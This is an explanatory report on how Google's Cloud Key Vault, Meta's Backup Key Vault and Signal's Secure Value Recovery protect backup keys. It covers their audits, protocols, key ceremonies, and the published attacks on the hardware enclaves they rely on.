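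The audit's only medium-severity finding was that Google had not deployed the prober, a monitoring tool meant to check each fleet's public keys and update logs every few minutes and raise an alarm if a chip went offline. The prober would reveal a stolen card, or tampering with the messages between chips during setup. Without it, the update log would have been much less useful. Hemmel and colleagues give no fix for the finding, and it contradicts the start of their report, where they praise the prober as "always-active".

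On 1 August the auditors visited one data centre and chose two cards to inspect. The firmware they read from the chips matched copies they had built themselves from the source code they had reviewed. This is better evidence than a company's word about what its servers run. But with the firmware of the time, they had to check every chip in a fleet to confirm that Google had set it up correctly, so checking two did not confirm any complete fleet. Newer firmware lets an auditor check a whole fleet through one member, if the auditor trusts the keys the chips use to identify themselves.

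The auditors also asked how Google would get rid of broken cards. A chip that no longer works may still contain the keys to its whole fleet, and Google can't wipe it with an update if it won't start. Google planned to lock the card in a cabinet until a trained technician could crush the chip in a grommet press, a hand tool for punching metal rings into fabric. The rest of the card would then go through the data centre's shredder, which cuts too coarsely to reliably destroy such a small chip. Google had not yet written the procedure down, but the auditors saw the destruction facilities, and a technician they spoke to knew the steps.

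NCC Group's auditors did not consider chips compromised before setup. They also did not test Titan's physical defences, although their threat model included an attacker stealing a card and breaking open its chip. Teams inside and outside Google had tested some of those defences, but NCC Group did not review the results.

Hemmel and colleagues write that the vault was also not meant to prevent malicious Android updates. Google has the keys that sign Android, and it controls Google Play services, the closed-source software that prepares the backups. A compromised version of Google Play services could copy the data before encrypting it, or set the vault to allow 255 guesses instead of ten.

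The auditors also assumed that Google's staff were not trying to deceive them, which is normal when a company pays for an audit but limits what the audit can show. NCC Group tested whether a rogue employee could get at a customer's backup. Kensinger made the broader claim that even Google could not get at one, and the audit supports only part of that claim.

### What the vault protects in 2026

Google's *Android Security Paper* (2026) still describes the vault much as Kensinger did, with keys spread across several data centres and guesses limited by custom firmware. The vault protects backed-up app data on phones with Android 9 or later.

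The vault now appears to protect passkeys too. A passkey is a private key that a device uses in place of a password to log in to a website or app. In 2022 Google began copying passkeys between a customer's Android devices in encrypted form. A customer who loses a phone can recover the passkeys with the phone's screen lock, and secure hardware at Google allows at most ten attempts for each device. Google did not name the Cloud Key Vault in its announcement, but some details match. For example, changing the screen lock resets the count, and the vault can give a new PIN a new counter.

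Stronger evidence comes from Chrome's source code, where one file checks a signed list of public keys for a "recovery key store" (Chromium, 2025). The built-in certificate for checking the list belongs to the "Google Cloud Key Vault Service Root CA", which Google created in May 2018 and which is valid until May 2038. SecurityWeek reported that people who use passkeys on a computer can now recover them with either an Android screen lock or a separate Google Password Manager PIN.

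This makes the vault a more valuable target. In 2018 an attacker who got past it could read a customer's app data. Now the attacker could get the keys to the customer's passkeys, which could let them log in to many other accounts. Hemmel and colleagues had expected the damage from a successful attack to grow as Google found new uses for the vault.

The vault can't protect a key after releasing it. *Pass the Passkey*, by researchers at Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42, reports that malware already on a customer's Windows computer could capture the master key to all their passkeys once Chrome had recovered it. Android Authority's *Think passkeys protect you from hacking and malware?* (August 2026) noted that the attacks did not break the cryptography. The researchers also did not break into the vault's chips.

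An attacker could also get the master key through a separate Google system, described in Unit 42's *Google Cloud Authenticator*, that runs in an enclave and handles passkeys for Chrome on computers. Each computer stores an encrypted copy of the master key that only this system can decrypt. An attacker who had that copy and could break into the enclave would not need the vault or the PIN. For these customers, the erasure rule on the Titan chips protects only one of the places where the key could be stolen.

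Google does not seem to have published another audit of the vault since 2018, and its 2026 paper links only to Kensinger's announcement. Walfish promised a fuller description of the firmware, but in July 2026 Google's website still had the March 2018 version, marked as a work in progress. Anyone who saved each edition of the signed list could see when new fleets appeared, because an update forces a fleet to make new keys. But outsiders can't tell from a public key which firmware the chips are running or whether anyone outside Google has inspected it.

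## Meta's backup vault for WhatsApp and Messenger

WhatsApp, which Meta owns, encrypts messages so that only the people in a chat can read them. Until 2021 this protection did not cover the chat backups that the app saved to Google Drive or iCloud, so the storage company might have been able to read them. In September 2021 Meta, then called Facebook, announced an optional kind of backup that neither it nor the storage company could read. The key to such a backup goes into a key store called the Backup Key Vault, which Messenger now uses too.

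According to Meta's *WhatsApp end-to-end encrypted backups*, users can protect the backup key with a password or keep it themselves as a 64-digit number. Users who keep the number do not depend on the vault, because the phone never sends the key there.

Apple and Google each store both the encrypted backup and the key to it. With WhatsApp, Meta stores the key and Apple or Google stores the backup. An attacker who broke into the vault, or a government that ordered Meta to open it, would still need to get the backup from another company. WhatsApp's technical description of the vault, *Security of End-To-End Encrypted Backups* (2021), recommends leaving WhatsApp out of the phone's general backup, which may otherwise put a second copy of the chats in the cloud without the vault's protection.

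### How OPAQUE combines a password with a secret in the HSM

In the 2023 talk *WhatsApp End-to-End Encrypted Backups*, Lewi compared two ways for a phone to prove that its user knows the password. The phone could send the HSM an encrypted hash of the password, as Google's phones do. Meta instead chose a protocol called OPAQUE, in which the HSM never receives the password or a hash of it.

OPAQUE uses the same kind of arithmetic as Apple's protocol. When a customer turns on encrypted backups, the phone generates a random 256-bit backup key $K$. It then registers the key with the vault:

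1. The phone turns the password into a number $h$, picks a random number $r$ and sends $h^r$ to the HSM.
2. The HSM picks a secret number $s$ for this customer and sends back $(h^r)^s$.
3. The phone knows $r$, so it can remove it, which leaves $h^s$. It stretches the password and $h^s$ together to get an encryption key $e$ and a private key $c$.
4. The phone encrypts $K$ with $e$. It sends the result to the HSM with the public key $g^c$, all encrypted so that only the HSM can read it.

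Computing $e$ requires both the password and $s$. The phone never obtains $s$, and the HSM can't infer anything about the password from $h^r$, because any password could have produced the same value with a different $r$. The phone gets $h^s$ only for the password its user typed, so each new guess requires a new reply from the HSM.

*End-to-End Encrypted Backups Security Assessment* (Doussot, Lacharité and Schorn, 2021), NCC Group's audit of the vault, describes $s$ as derived from a master seed, whereas Lewi's slides show it as a fresh random number. In both accounts, each customer has a different $s$. If all customers shared the same $s$, two people with the same password would get the same $h^s$, and an attacker could prepare a table of common passwords that worked against everyone.

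To recover the key on a new phone, the customer types the password and the protocol continues as follows:

1. The phone sends $h^r$, with a new $r$, and a temporary public key.
2. The HSM takes one off the number of attempts left. It then sends back $(h^r)^s$ with a signature, and a temporary public key of its own.
3. The phone checks the signature and computes $e$ and $c$ as before.
4. The phone and the HSM agree on a session key, which works only if the phone has the right $c$.
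5. The HSM resets the number of attempts and sends the encrypted $K$, wrapped in a second layer of encryption under the session key.
6. The phone removes both layers.

The HSM deducts an attempt before it replies, so an attempt that the phone abandons halfway still counts. After ten failures the HSM locks the record permanently. A success resets the count, so an insider could in principle try nine passwords, wait for the customer to recover a backup, and try nine more. This would give the insider few extra guesses, since most people need the vault only when they change phones.

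OPAQUE gives strong passwords some extra protection. In Google's design, as Walfish describes it, the phone sends a hash that is enough to open the inner layer of the escrow record. Someone who had stolen a fleet's private key and recorded a recovery could therefore open that record without guessing the password, however strong it was. A recording of an OPAQUE recovery contains only $h^r$, so the thief would still have to guess the password.

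Anyone who got hold of $s$ and the contents of the record could still find a weak password offline, by computing $c$ for each guess and checking it against $g^c$. Each guess would take 100,000 rounds of hashing, ten times the number Katalov found at Apple, but the auditors rated the hashing as weak. WhatsApp replied that a method needing more memory would not suit many of its customers' phones.

Systems that use OPAQUE usually split the server's secret among several machines, so that an attacker who breaks into one cannot guess passwords offline. Meta instead relies on each HSM to protect the secret. Lewi listed splitting it as possible future work.

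### Five HSMs and a hash tree

The HSMs work in groups of five, which Meta calls islands. Each island stores some customers' records, and its HSMs use Raft, a widely used consensus protocol, to keep their data in sync. As in Apple's clusters, a majority must accept each change, so an operator can't gain extra guesses by splitting an island.

WhatsApp placed the HSMs in five data centres so that an island could keep working if one HSM failed while another's data centre was cut off. As with Google's fleets, nobody can add an HSM to an island once the island is in service.

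Millions of records would not fit inside the HSMs, so Meta keeps them encrypted on ordinary storage. An insider could not read them but could put back an old copy, such as one from before a user replaced a weak password. The HSM detects this with a Merkle tree, the kind of hash tree that protects Google's failure counters. The HSM stores the tree's top value internally, and an altered or outdated record won't match it.

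An attacker who controls the storage can therefore destroy records but can't alter them unnoticed. Doussot and colleagues likewise found that someone who controlled the server housing each HSM could at most delete or lock accounts. The auditors had reported, as a low-severity problem, that part of this server's software ran with full administrator rights. WhatsApp answered that its design protected customers' keys even from someone with complete control of the machine.

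### The plan for the key ceremony

Each HSM runs the manufacturer's firmware and a program on top of it, written by Meta, that carries out OPAQUE and enforces the guess limit. The HSMs appear to be Entrust's, since the auditors cite the user guide for Entrust's nShield Solo.

The auditors reconstructed the setup procedure from Meta's scripts and a page on its internal wiki. They do not describe attending a ceremony, so their report is evidence of Meta's plan but not of whether Meta followed it.

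Staff would first create a set of administrator cards and a set of signing cards. The signing cards guard two keys, one for signing Meta's program and the other for signing its configuration file. According to the wiki, using either set would require three of its five cards. When the auditors saw the script that created the cards, it was still set to one out of one, which would have let a single person authorise anything. Their report does not include the numbers Meta finally used.

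The first HSM would then generate the island's keys. Staff would copy the encrypted key files to the machines housing the other four HSMs and use the administrator cards to let those HSMs join. Doussot and colleagues advised Meta to write down exactly how staff should copy the files. Another script would check each HSM's configuration, but it was not ready for the auditors to review.

Next, five participants would each build Meta's program from its source code on their own computers and hash the result. If malware on one computer altered the program, that computer's hash would differ from the other four. Staff would then build the program once more on a machine attached to one of the HSMs, sign it with the signing cards and load it.

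The wiki's instructions were to compare hashes after the signing. The auditors wanted participants to compare them before, which is safer because someone could keep a copy of a bad program with a valid signature and load it later, even if everyone in the room had rejected it. The instructions also called for all five people to sign, but with a quorum of three, three signatures would be enough.

Matching hashes show that five people built the same source code, but not that the code is safe. NCC Group had reviewed the code for flaws, but its public report gives no hash of the finished program, so outsiders could not confirm that the participants later built the version the auditors had approved.

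Finally, staff would wipe both sets of cards by formatting them with a utility from the HSM's manufacturer, though the same report says elsewhere that Meta destroys the cards. The auditors recommended that staff break the chips with a hammer, scissors or a shredder if there was any doubt about whether formatting erased the keys. Apple put its cards in a blender, which a witness can watch, but a formatted card looks unchanged, so a witness has to trust the software that wiped it.

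### Why the signing cards mattered most

This type of HSM stores a list of permissions with each key. For two of the island's three main keys, those permissions let any program with the right signature export the key unencrypted. The auditors thought Meta probably needed this so that it could store encrypted copies of the keys on the machine housing the HSM. From their description, it appears that the third key could not be exported this way, but a signed program could use it to decrypt data.

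The hardware would therefore not have stopped a properly signed program from copying out keys, or from decrypting records and guessing their passwords without limit. Customers were safe only if Meta's program did none of this and nobody could sign another program that did. Anyone who kept enough working cards to meet the signing quorum could have defeated these protections with a short program.

Entrust's HSMs can let a quorum of administrator cards recover keys from lost or damaged signing cards, so wiping the signing cards would not have been enough with this feature on. Meta's script turned it off for both signing keys. Doussot and colleagues recommended turning it off for the whole island too, in case someone forgot the setting when creating a key.

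The signing material also had to be kept secure before the ceremony ended. According to one of the audit's medium-severity findings, Meta had left a key-signing file in a less secure environment, where an attacker might have used it to bypass the HSMs completely. Meta fixed this before launch.

Because customers had to take so much on trust, the auditors suggested making the ceremony more convincing by including participants from outside the company, or at least people who had not designed the system. They also suggested that staff unpack the HSMs during the ceremony, inspect them for tampering, film the event from several angles and invite the public to examine the recordings and paperwork.

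Some organisations have opened their ceremonies to outsiders. The body that manages the internet's root domain names holds one about four times a year, and representatives of the internet community take part. The ceremony for the cryptocurrency Zcash had five main participants in different places, and a journalist watched at one of them. Three rehearsals beforehand uncovered problems in the software.

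WhatsApp told the auditors that it had followed their guidance "as appropriate". The report does not say whether that included outside witnesses or a video.

### What the audit found

Three NCC Group consultants, working remotely, spent 35 person-days on the audit over five weeks in the summer of 2021. They mostly read code but also ran some tests. They checked the fixes at the end of August.

| Severity | Findings | Fully fixed before release |
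|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | 1 |
| Medium | 9 | 9 |
| Low | 7 | 1 |
| Informational | 6 | 4 |
| Total | 23 | 15 |

The high-severity finding was a 512-bit RSA key that Meta used to sign other keys. Researchers first broke an RSA key of this length in 1999. An attacker who broke Meta's key could have impersonated the HSMs and decrypted customers' backups without accessing the real HSMs.

Another finding led Doussot and colleagues to describe an attack that works against OPAQUE in general. An attacker inside the company's network poses as the HSM and waits for a customer to recover a backup. When the phone sends $h^r$, the attacker returns the same number, as an HSM would if its secret were 1. The phone removes $r$ and gets $h$, which depends only on the password.

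The attacker has already chosen a common password and calculated the rest of the reply to match it. The phone carries on if the customer uses that password and stops with an error if not, so the attacker learns whether the guess was right. The attacker needs to do the slow stretching only once per password and can then send the same reply to every customer. The real HSM never takes part, so its count does not change.

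Auditors found a version of this problem in Meta's system, where phones largely trusted whichever HSM they reached when they first registered. Meta has since fixed it. The HSM now signs its reply, and WhatsApp's app includes the public keys of the real HSMs, so a phone can recognise a false one. Customers still depend on the app, which Meta writes.

Two of the low-severity problems that Meta left in place affect customers directly. A thief who copies the backup key from a phone once can go on decrypting later backups, because the key stays the same unless the customer turns encrypted backups off and on again. WhatsApp said it did not want to make replacing the key easier because the phone would have to upload the whole backup again, which could be expensive on a mobile connection. Insiders could also lock or delete accounts, though WhatsApp said only a few system administrators could do this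 on a large scale.

The auditors also recorded, as an informational finding, that nobody could update the firmware, Meta's program or its configuration once the HSMs were in service. WhatsApp accepted this and said it was "intentionally limiting our access" to protect customers' encryption. Like Apple, Meta would have to set up new HSMs to fix a flaw in the firmware, which Entrust makes. Meta would then have to release a new version of WhatsApp containing the new HSMs' public keys.

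That makes the quality of the HSMs especially important, but the review excluded the manufacturer's hardware and firmware because they are proprietary. NCC Group assumed that they had no flaw that would let anyone extract the keys. Both critical flaws in Google's vault had been in the chips' firmware. NCC Group did review Meta's program, which was written in a language that prevents many common memory errors.

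The audit also did not cover how phones encrypt the backups. *Injection Attacks Against End-to-End Encrypted Applications* (2024) later reported weaknesses there, which an attacker could exploit by sending messages to a user and watching how the encrypted backup changed. In one of the attacks on WhatsApp, the attacker could test guesses about which attachments a backup contained without the decryption key, so even a perfect key vault would not have prevented it.

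### What the formal analysis proved

NCC Group looked for mistakes in the code and did not analyse OPAQUE itself. Gareth Davies, Julia Hesse and colleagues examined whether WhatsApp's protocol would be secure if all the code worked correctly. They wrote a mathematical model of what a secure backup system must do and compared the protocol with it, according to *Are your backup data secure?*, an article from the SNSF, the Swiss science foundation that funded Hesse's work.

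The researchers concluded that the company could no longer read the backups. Even an attacker who controlled all of WhatsApp's ordinary servers would get only ten attempts at a password before the HSM made the key inaccessible. The proof assumes that the HSMs keep their secrets and that nobody can change their code. It can't show whether Meta wiped the cards or loaded the right program. The researchers learned how the system worked from WhatsApp's documents and from the employees who built it. Hesse saw no reason for the company to lie to them, but acknowledged that they had relied on its word.

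The analysis also found that an attacker who controlled the servers could get more than ten guesses. When a customer changes the password, the system normally deletes the old record and makes a new one. The attacker could keep the old record available and make ten guesses on each, so twenty records for the same customer would allow 200 guesses. The hash tree probably does not prevent this, because an old record that the HSM never deleted is still genuine.

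A surviving old record could be a problem for someone who replaces a weak password with a strong one. WhatsApp told NCC Group that customers had to turn encrypted backups off and on again to get a new backup key. If changing the password doesn't change the key, the old record and the old password would together still open current backups.

Hesse recommends a strong password from the start. She said that giving an attacker 200 guesses instead of ten would matter for a six-digit PIN, because so many people choose popular ones, but not for an eight-character password that includes a special character.

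### Messenger's keys and Cloudflare's signature

WhatsApp recognises the vault's HSMs by public keys in the app, so Meta has to update the app before it can move users to new HSMs. For Messenger, Meta wanted to introduce new HSMs without an app update. In May 2026 it explained on its engineering blog that Messenger now receives the HSMs' public keys from the vault.

Sending keys from a server would normally make it much easier for Meta to redirect phones, because the server could send a false key to one person, who might never notice. A false key in an app update is easier to catch because it goes to many people and researchers can find it by examining the app. To guard against false keys from the server, Messenger accepts a public key only if both Meta and Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company, have signed it. Cloudflare also keeps a log of every set of keys.

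Someone at Meta who wanted to redirect a Messenger user this way would therefore need Cloudflare to sign the false key, and Cloudflare would have a record of it. Of the safeguards that Apple, Google and Meta describe for their vaults' public keys, only this one requires another company's agreement.

Cloudflare's signature does not show that the HSMs behind a key are safe. Meta's announcement does not say that Cloudflare inspects the HSMs, attends the ceremony or checks that staff have wiped the cards. It also does not say whether outsiders can read the log. Because Meta writes the Messenger app, it could release a version that no longer required Cloudflare's signature.

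Meta's second promise deals more directly with the ceremony. Meta said it would use the same blog page to publish evidence that it had deployed each new HSM fleet securely. Customers could check this evidence by following the audit instructions in the current edition of Meta's technical paper, which is on WhatsApp's website. The 2021 edition had no such instructions.

In late May 2026 the page contained the promise but no evidence. Meta could still have been keeping its word, because it said it usually deploys new HSMs only once every few years. But the promise covers only future deployments. For the HSMs Meta set up in 2021, customers still have NCC Group's description of the plan and WhatsApp's statement that it followed the advice where appropriate.

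## Signal's Secure Value Recovery and the attacks on enclaves

Signal is an encrypted messaging app from a US nonprofit, and its key store is a service called Secure Value Recovery (SVR). Apple, Google and Meta bind themselves by destroying cards or keys, but Signal destroys nothing and can write new code for SVR and start it on new machines whenever it likes. The main restraint is the app on each customer's phone, which gives its secret only to enclave code it recognises.

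Every release of the app includes the fingerprints of the enclave code it will accept. Signal publishes the source code of both the app and the enclaves, so anyone can compile the enclave code and check that its fingerprint matches. Outsiders can therefore learn which rules protect the secrets without attending a ceremony or relying on a hired auditor, which they can't do for the other three companies' vaults.

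Users still have to trust the processor and the app. Signal could add a harmful enclave's fingerprint to the app's list of accepted enclaves, but it would have to do so publicly or release an app that didn't match its published source.

### The first version and its critics

Signal first wanted SVR for backing up contact lists. The app finds a user's friends through the phone numbers in their address book. Many people wanted to use Signal without giving out their number, but jlund explained in December 2019 that usernames would not be saved in the address book. Someone who lost their phone would lose those contacts unless Signal stored a copy of the list, encrypted so that Signal couldn't read it.

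The first version ran on SGX, Intel's enclave technology. Signal spread its users over many groups of enclaves, and if a machine failed, a new group of healthy machines could take over the old group's data. Before the transfer, the enclaves checked the fingerprints of each other's code, as users' phones do when they connect to an enclave, so that an operator could not slip in a machine with altered code.

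Signal also prepared for attacks on speculative execution, in which a processor saves time by guessing which instructions come next and starting on them early. Wrong guesses can leave traces that reveal secret data. Signal's build tools added an instruction before every conditional branch that makes the processor wait until the branch is decided. This would slow most software far too much, but a slight delay is acceptable for SVR. Phones also rejected any server that lacked Intel's latest security updates.

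Signal began pressing its users to choose a PIN in 2020. The cryptographer Matthew Green objected, partly because the app reminded people repeatedly and then blocked them until they chose one, without explaining clearly that this would upload their contacts. Green expected people to choose weak PINs, and said he had picked the simplest four-digit one the app allowed.

Green's larger objection was to SGX, which researchers had already broken several times. He was especially worried about how SVR copied its data. An enclave would send everything it stored to a new enclave that proved itself genuine with a signature, made using a secret attestation key in the processor. An attacker who extracted this key from a single processor and controlled Signal's servers could pass off an ordinary program as an enclave. The program would receive every user's record, and the attacker could then guess the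 PINs offline.

Researchers had just extracted such a key. *SGAxe*, a 2020 paper, applied an earlier attack, which could read an enclave's memory, to the Intel enclaves that sign attestations. The attacker had to run software on a machine with a vulnerable processor but did not have to tamper with the hardware. With the key, the researchers could make fake enclaves pass as genuine, and they used Signal as one of two examples of the possible consequences. Intel's patch stopped further thefts of this kind from updated machines.

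Wladimir Palant, a software developer who writes about security, suggested that a government might not need to break SGX. Intel and Signal are both American, so the US government could order Intel to certify a malicious enclave. Palant also doubted that public source code would protect people for long. Experts might check once or twice that the code on the servers matched the source, but Signal would keep updating the code, and he expected the checks to stop. He thought Signal should give up SGX and require strong passwords.

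### The second version and rewound memory

By the time Signal built the second version, SVR2, Intel's server processors could give an enclave hundreds of gigabytes of memory. According to the notes in Signal's public code, this let it replace the many groups of enclaves with a single group, each enclave holding a copy of the whole database. The records are small enough that *Secret Key Recovery in a Global-Scale End-to-End Encryption System* (Connell, Fang and colleagues, 2024) reports 18.5 gigabytes of memory use on each server for 100 million customers. Two of the paper's five authors worked at Signal and three at the University of California, Berkeley.

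The larger memory had weaker protection against physical tampering. The processor encrypted the data, but an attacker with a device between the processor and the memory chips could put back an old encrypted page, and the processor would accept it. Signal had kept the failed-attempt counts off the disk so that an operator couldn't restore old copies of them, but this attack made it possible to restore old copies in memory.

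The first version relied on Raft, the consensus protocol that Meta's HSMs also use. In Raft, one machine, the leader, records each event, such as a PIN attempt, in a log that the other machines copy. Connell and colleagues found that an attacker who could restore the leader's memory to an earlier state could make unlimited guesses. This would erase an attempt from the leader's memory, and the leader would then write a different one in the same place in the log. The other machines would accept it because ordinary Raft does not compare the contents of log entries.

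Signal changed the protocol in three ways. The first was to give each log entry a hash computed from that entry and all the earlier ones. A machine that receives an entry recalculates the hash and rejects the entry if its own history is different.

This doesn't help if the attacker can assemble a majority that includes the rewound machine and others that missed the first attempt. Signal therefore also made the quorum larger. If a group has $m$ machines and must withstand the rewinding of $s$ of them at once, the quorum is

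$$\left\lfloor \frac{m+s}{2} \right\rfloor + 1$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. Signal's production system has seven machines and is designed to withstand two rewound ones, so the quorum is five. Any two groups of five out of seven share at least three members. At most two of those three have forgotten the attempt, so at least one remembers it and can object. With an ordinary majority of four, two groups might share only one member, and the attacker could rewind that one.

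The third change was an extra round of messages. The machines first confirm that they have seen an entry, then promise never to delete it. The enclave answers a customer's attempt only after a quorum has made this promise, so an attacker can't learn the result of a guess and then stop the group from recording it.

An attacker might instead rewind only the memory that holds one customer's count and leave the log alone. Each enclave therefore links the counts and the log in a hash tree, so that an old count no longer matches the current log. Google and Meta use similar trees for data outside their chips.

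The researchers published a mathematical proof that the new protocol is safe as long as nobody rewinds more than two machines at once. The larger quorum makes the service somewhat less reliable, because it stops working if three machines fail, whereas ordinary Raft with seven machines would keep running. Signal accepted this, writing in its notes on the code that it will "happily discard every secret in the system rather than expose one". NCC Group, which had examined Google's and Meta's vaults, also audited the SVR2 deployment.

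These changes protect the count from an attacker who can restore old memory, but not from one who can read the memory. Each SVR2 enclave holds all the data needed to check a PIN, so an attacker who reads the memory of any one of the seven can guess every customer's PIN offline.

### Splitting the secret between three kinds of enclave

The third version, SVR3, is meant to survive that kind of break. Signal runs one group of enclaves on Intel SGX in Microsoft's cloud, another on AMD's SEV-SNP in Google's cloud and a third on Amazon's Nitro in Amazon's cloud. An attacker needs to break all three to get a customer's secret.

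Jlund had described this plan in 2019 and pointed out an obstacle. In the first version, the phone proved that it knew the PIN by sending a token derived from it. If three servers each stored part of the secret and a copy of the same token, an attacker who broke into one of them could test PIN guesses offline against the token. The attacker could then use the correct PIN to get the other parts from the two secure servers.

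SVR3 avoids this by using the blinded exchange that begins WhatsApp's protocol, so that no server receives the PIN or anything derived from it that could be used to check guesses. When a customer creates a record, the exchange works roughly as follows:

1. Each of the three groups picks its own secret number for the customer. These are $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$.
2. The phone turns the PIN into a number $h$ and runs the blinded exchange with each group, which gives it $h^{s_1}$, $h^{s_2}$ and $h^{s_3}$.
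3. The phone splits the customer's secret into three shares and masks each share with one of these values.

A simple way to split a secret $K$ is to pick two random numbers, $K_1$ and $K_2$, and set $K_3 = K - K_1 - K_2$, using remainders as before. Adding all three gives $K$, but any two reveal nothing about it. The masked shares don't need to be in an enclave, because nobody can unmask them all without help from all three groups.

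To recover the secret, the customer types the PIN on a new phone, which repeats the exchange and removes the masks. A wrong PIN gives the wrong masks, so the shares add up to a meaningless value. Only the phone can check whether the PIN was right, so the groups can't count failures separately. Each group instead counts every request and deletes its secret number for that customer when the allowed requests run out. The phone can get a new allowance by making a new record.

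The number of guesses this gives an attacker depends on how many groups a recovery needs. Suppose there are $n$ groups, each answers $u$ requests, and a recovery needs $t+1$ of them. An attacker can get $nu$ answers in total and spends $t+1$ on each guess, which allows at most

$$\left\lfloor \frac{nu}{t+1} \right\rfloor$$

guesses. Signal has three groups and needs all three, so the attacker gets $u$ guesses, the same as with one server. If any two groups were enough, a limit of ten requests would allow 15 guesses, because the attacker could use different pairs.

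Needing all three also means customers can't recover their secrets if any one of the three clouds is out of service. If a group lost its data permanently, nobody could use the existing records again. Most customers wouldn't notice, since their phones also store the secret and could make a new record. But anyone who lost a phone after the failure and before making a new record would lose the secret.

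Splitting the secret is cheap. Connell and colleagues tested a system for 10 million customers, with five servers in each cloud, that cost $2,110 a month, or about $0.0025 per customer a year. Storing a secret took 365 milliseconds on average. About 70% of that time was spent waiting for the servers, and most of the rest was spent checking their attestations. The researchers report that recovery takes almost exactly as long. SafetyPin, the design by Dauterman and colleagues that also spreads the risk, needs far more hardware than a standard system.

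Signal rents and administers all the servers itself, and relies on the enclaves to protect the secrets from its own staff. It could have asked three separate organisations to run the servers, as the key recovery system Juicebox allows, but Connell and colleagues thought reliable and trustworthy partners would be hard to find and expensive.

### How far this answers the critics

SVR3 addresses much of Green's objection to SGX. If someone extracted an Intel attestation key and tricked the Intel group into copying its data to a fake enclave, they would have one secret number for each customer, but they could not test PINs offline without also getting into the AMD and Amazon groups.

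The researchers assume that an attacker is unlikely to have working attacks on all three before Signal notices a flaw and replaces the affected enclaves. But an undetected attacker could copy the data from one group and keep it until they found flaws in the other two, as long as the customer had not made a new record in the meantime.

Palant's concern about government orders is harder to dismiss. An order to Intel alone would no longer be enough, but Intel, AMD, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are all American companies. Microsoft and Google host two of the groups, and Amazon both makes the enclave technology and runs the data centre for its own. The US government could in principle give orders to all five companies and to Signal. It would need more companies to cooperate and keep quiet than before, but splitting the secret between countries would have been a stronger defence against this threat.

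The third version also gives outsiders more to check, because each group runs in a different environment and has its own fingerprint. The AMD fingerprint covers an entire virtual machine, including its operating system, so a reviewer has much more code to read than for the Intel version. Palant had doubted that people would keep checking even one fingerprint.

SVR3 also does not make a short PIN stronger. Someone who broke all three groups could try every four-digit PIN almost immediately, and only a long password would resist guessing.

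### Moving customers to new code

The enclaves share data only with enclaves that have the same fingerprint, so Signal can add a machine to an existing group only if the machine runs exactly the same code. Signal can therefore replace broken machines, which Google and Meta cannot do in their fleets, but it can't use a new machine to change the rules for existing records.

Security updates from Intel or AMD for their processors don't change the code, but Signal can't install them by restarting its machines, because a restart would erase the memory and the records in it. Instead, Signal adds updated machines to the group one by one, lets each copy the data, and then shuts down the old ones.

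Signal relies on customers' phones to move to new enclave code. It starts a new group running the new code and releases an app update that includes the code's fingerprint. Each phone that installs the update takes the secret from its own storage, or recovers it from the old group, and creates a record in the new group. Connell and colleagues write that an update takes about 90 days to reach everyone, so Signal runs both groups for that long.

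As with Google's vault, phones move to new code by making new records, and the new code can't open the old ones. Signal's phones check the code itself against the fingerprint in the app, whereas Google's phones check a signature on a list of public keys, which doesn't show what code the chips are running.

Signal can therefore redirect its users by changing the app's list of fingerprints. A government seeking access could order Signal to write an enclave without a guess limit and add its fingerprint to the list. Phones would move their secrets there automatically with the next update, and most users would never know. Someone who read the changes to the public source code could find out, but this might happen only after many phones had updated.

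### Which version is running, and what the message backups use

In July 2024, SVR2 was in production and Signal was still deploying SVR3. Connell and colleagues wrote that millions of people already had an initial version of SVR3. According to *Releases*, Signal's notes on the software library its apps share, a 2024 update added SVR3 support to all the apps. The same update retired old SVR2 enclaves, though this may only have been a move to newer SVR2 code.

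It is unclear whether SVR3 has since fully replaced SVR2. This matters a lot for users with short PINs. If their secrets are still stored in SVR2, an attacker needs to break only Intel's enclaves, and the protection from AMD and Amazon does not apply.

In 2020 Green predicted that Signal would not build something as complex as SVR just for contact lists, and that message backups would come next. Signal introduced backups in 2025 but did not protect them in the way he feared. According to *Secure Signal Backups*, which quotes the company's announcement, the backups are optional and the app refreshes them every day. Users can store all their text messages and the last 45 days of media for free, or pay $1.99 a month to keep older media.

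A 64-character recovery key protects each backup. Even if each character had only 16 possible values, the key would have 256 bits, so nobody could guess it offline. The user has to keep it somewhere safe, as with WhatsApp's 64-digit option. The key is close to the strong password that Palant wanted.

Signal nevertheless uses enclaves for these backups, but for a different purpose, which is to protect deleted messages. In an ordinary conversation, the app keeps changing its encryption keys, so someone who breaks into a phone today can't use what they find to decrypt messages that the owner deleted last year. Cryptographers call this forward secrecy. A recovery key undermines it because the key has to stay the same for the customer to use it after losing the phone. An attacker who had saved copies of old backups and later got the key could open all of them and read messages that the customer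 had since deleted.

*STEBR* (Singh 2026), which proposes a new backup system, demonstrates this attack on designs that use a single unchanging key. Signal's solution, described in *Forward Secrecy for Signal Secure Backups* (Connell 2026), is to mix a second secret, called a forward secrecy token, into the encryption of each backup. A new deployment of SVR stores the material needed to recreate the token. When the phone makes a new backup, it overwrites the old token with a new one. Someone with an old backup and the recovery key can't open that backup, because its token no longer exists.

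In this role, the enclave's most important function is to erase old tokens. An ordinary database could also overwrite a token, but Signal's staff could have secretly kept a copy. The protection against rewound memory matters here too, since an old copy of the memory would contain an old token. But a break in the enclaves would do far less damage here than it would to customers' PINs. Someone who stole every token would still need the recovery key to read anything, so customers would lose forward secrecy but keep the main protection.

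Connell describes the existing recovery system as a group of enclaves that stores secrets "and associated PINs". That description fits SVR2 better than SVR3, whose enclaves never store a PIN. But it is weak evidence, because it comes from a short summary for a conference audience and he may have left out details.

### Tapping the memory

Three attacks published in the autumn of 2025 showed that physical attacks on enclaves had become much cheaper. All three target the connection between a processor and its memory chips. The processor encrypts everything it sends over this connection, but it always turns the same data at the same address into the same encrypted value. An attacker who can watch or interfere with the traffic can exploit this without breaking the encryption. The security company Hacken stresses in *SGX WireTap and Battering RAM* that two of the attacks do not depend on software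 bugs.

In the Battering RAM attack, researchers at universities in Belgium and Britain used a device that cost about $50 and fits between the processor and a memory module. It let them read and change the contents of SGX enclaves on Intel machines, and defeat attestation on AMD machines so that a virtual machine with hidden changes could pass as genuine.

*WireTap*, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, recovered an Intel server's attestation key just by observing memory traffic, using less than $1,000 of equipment. *SGAxe* had obtained the same kind of secret through software.

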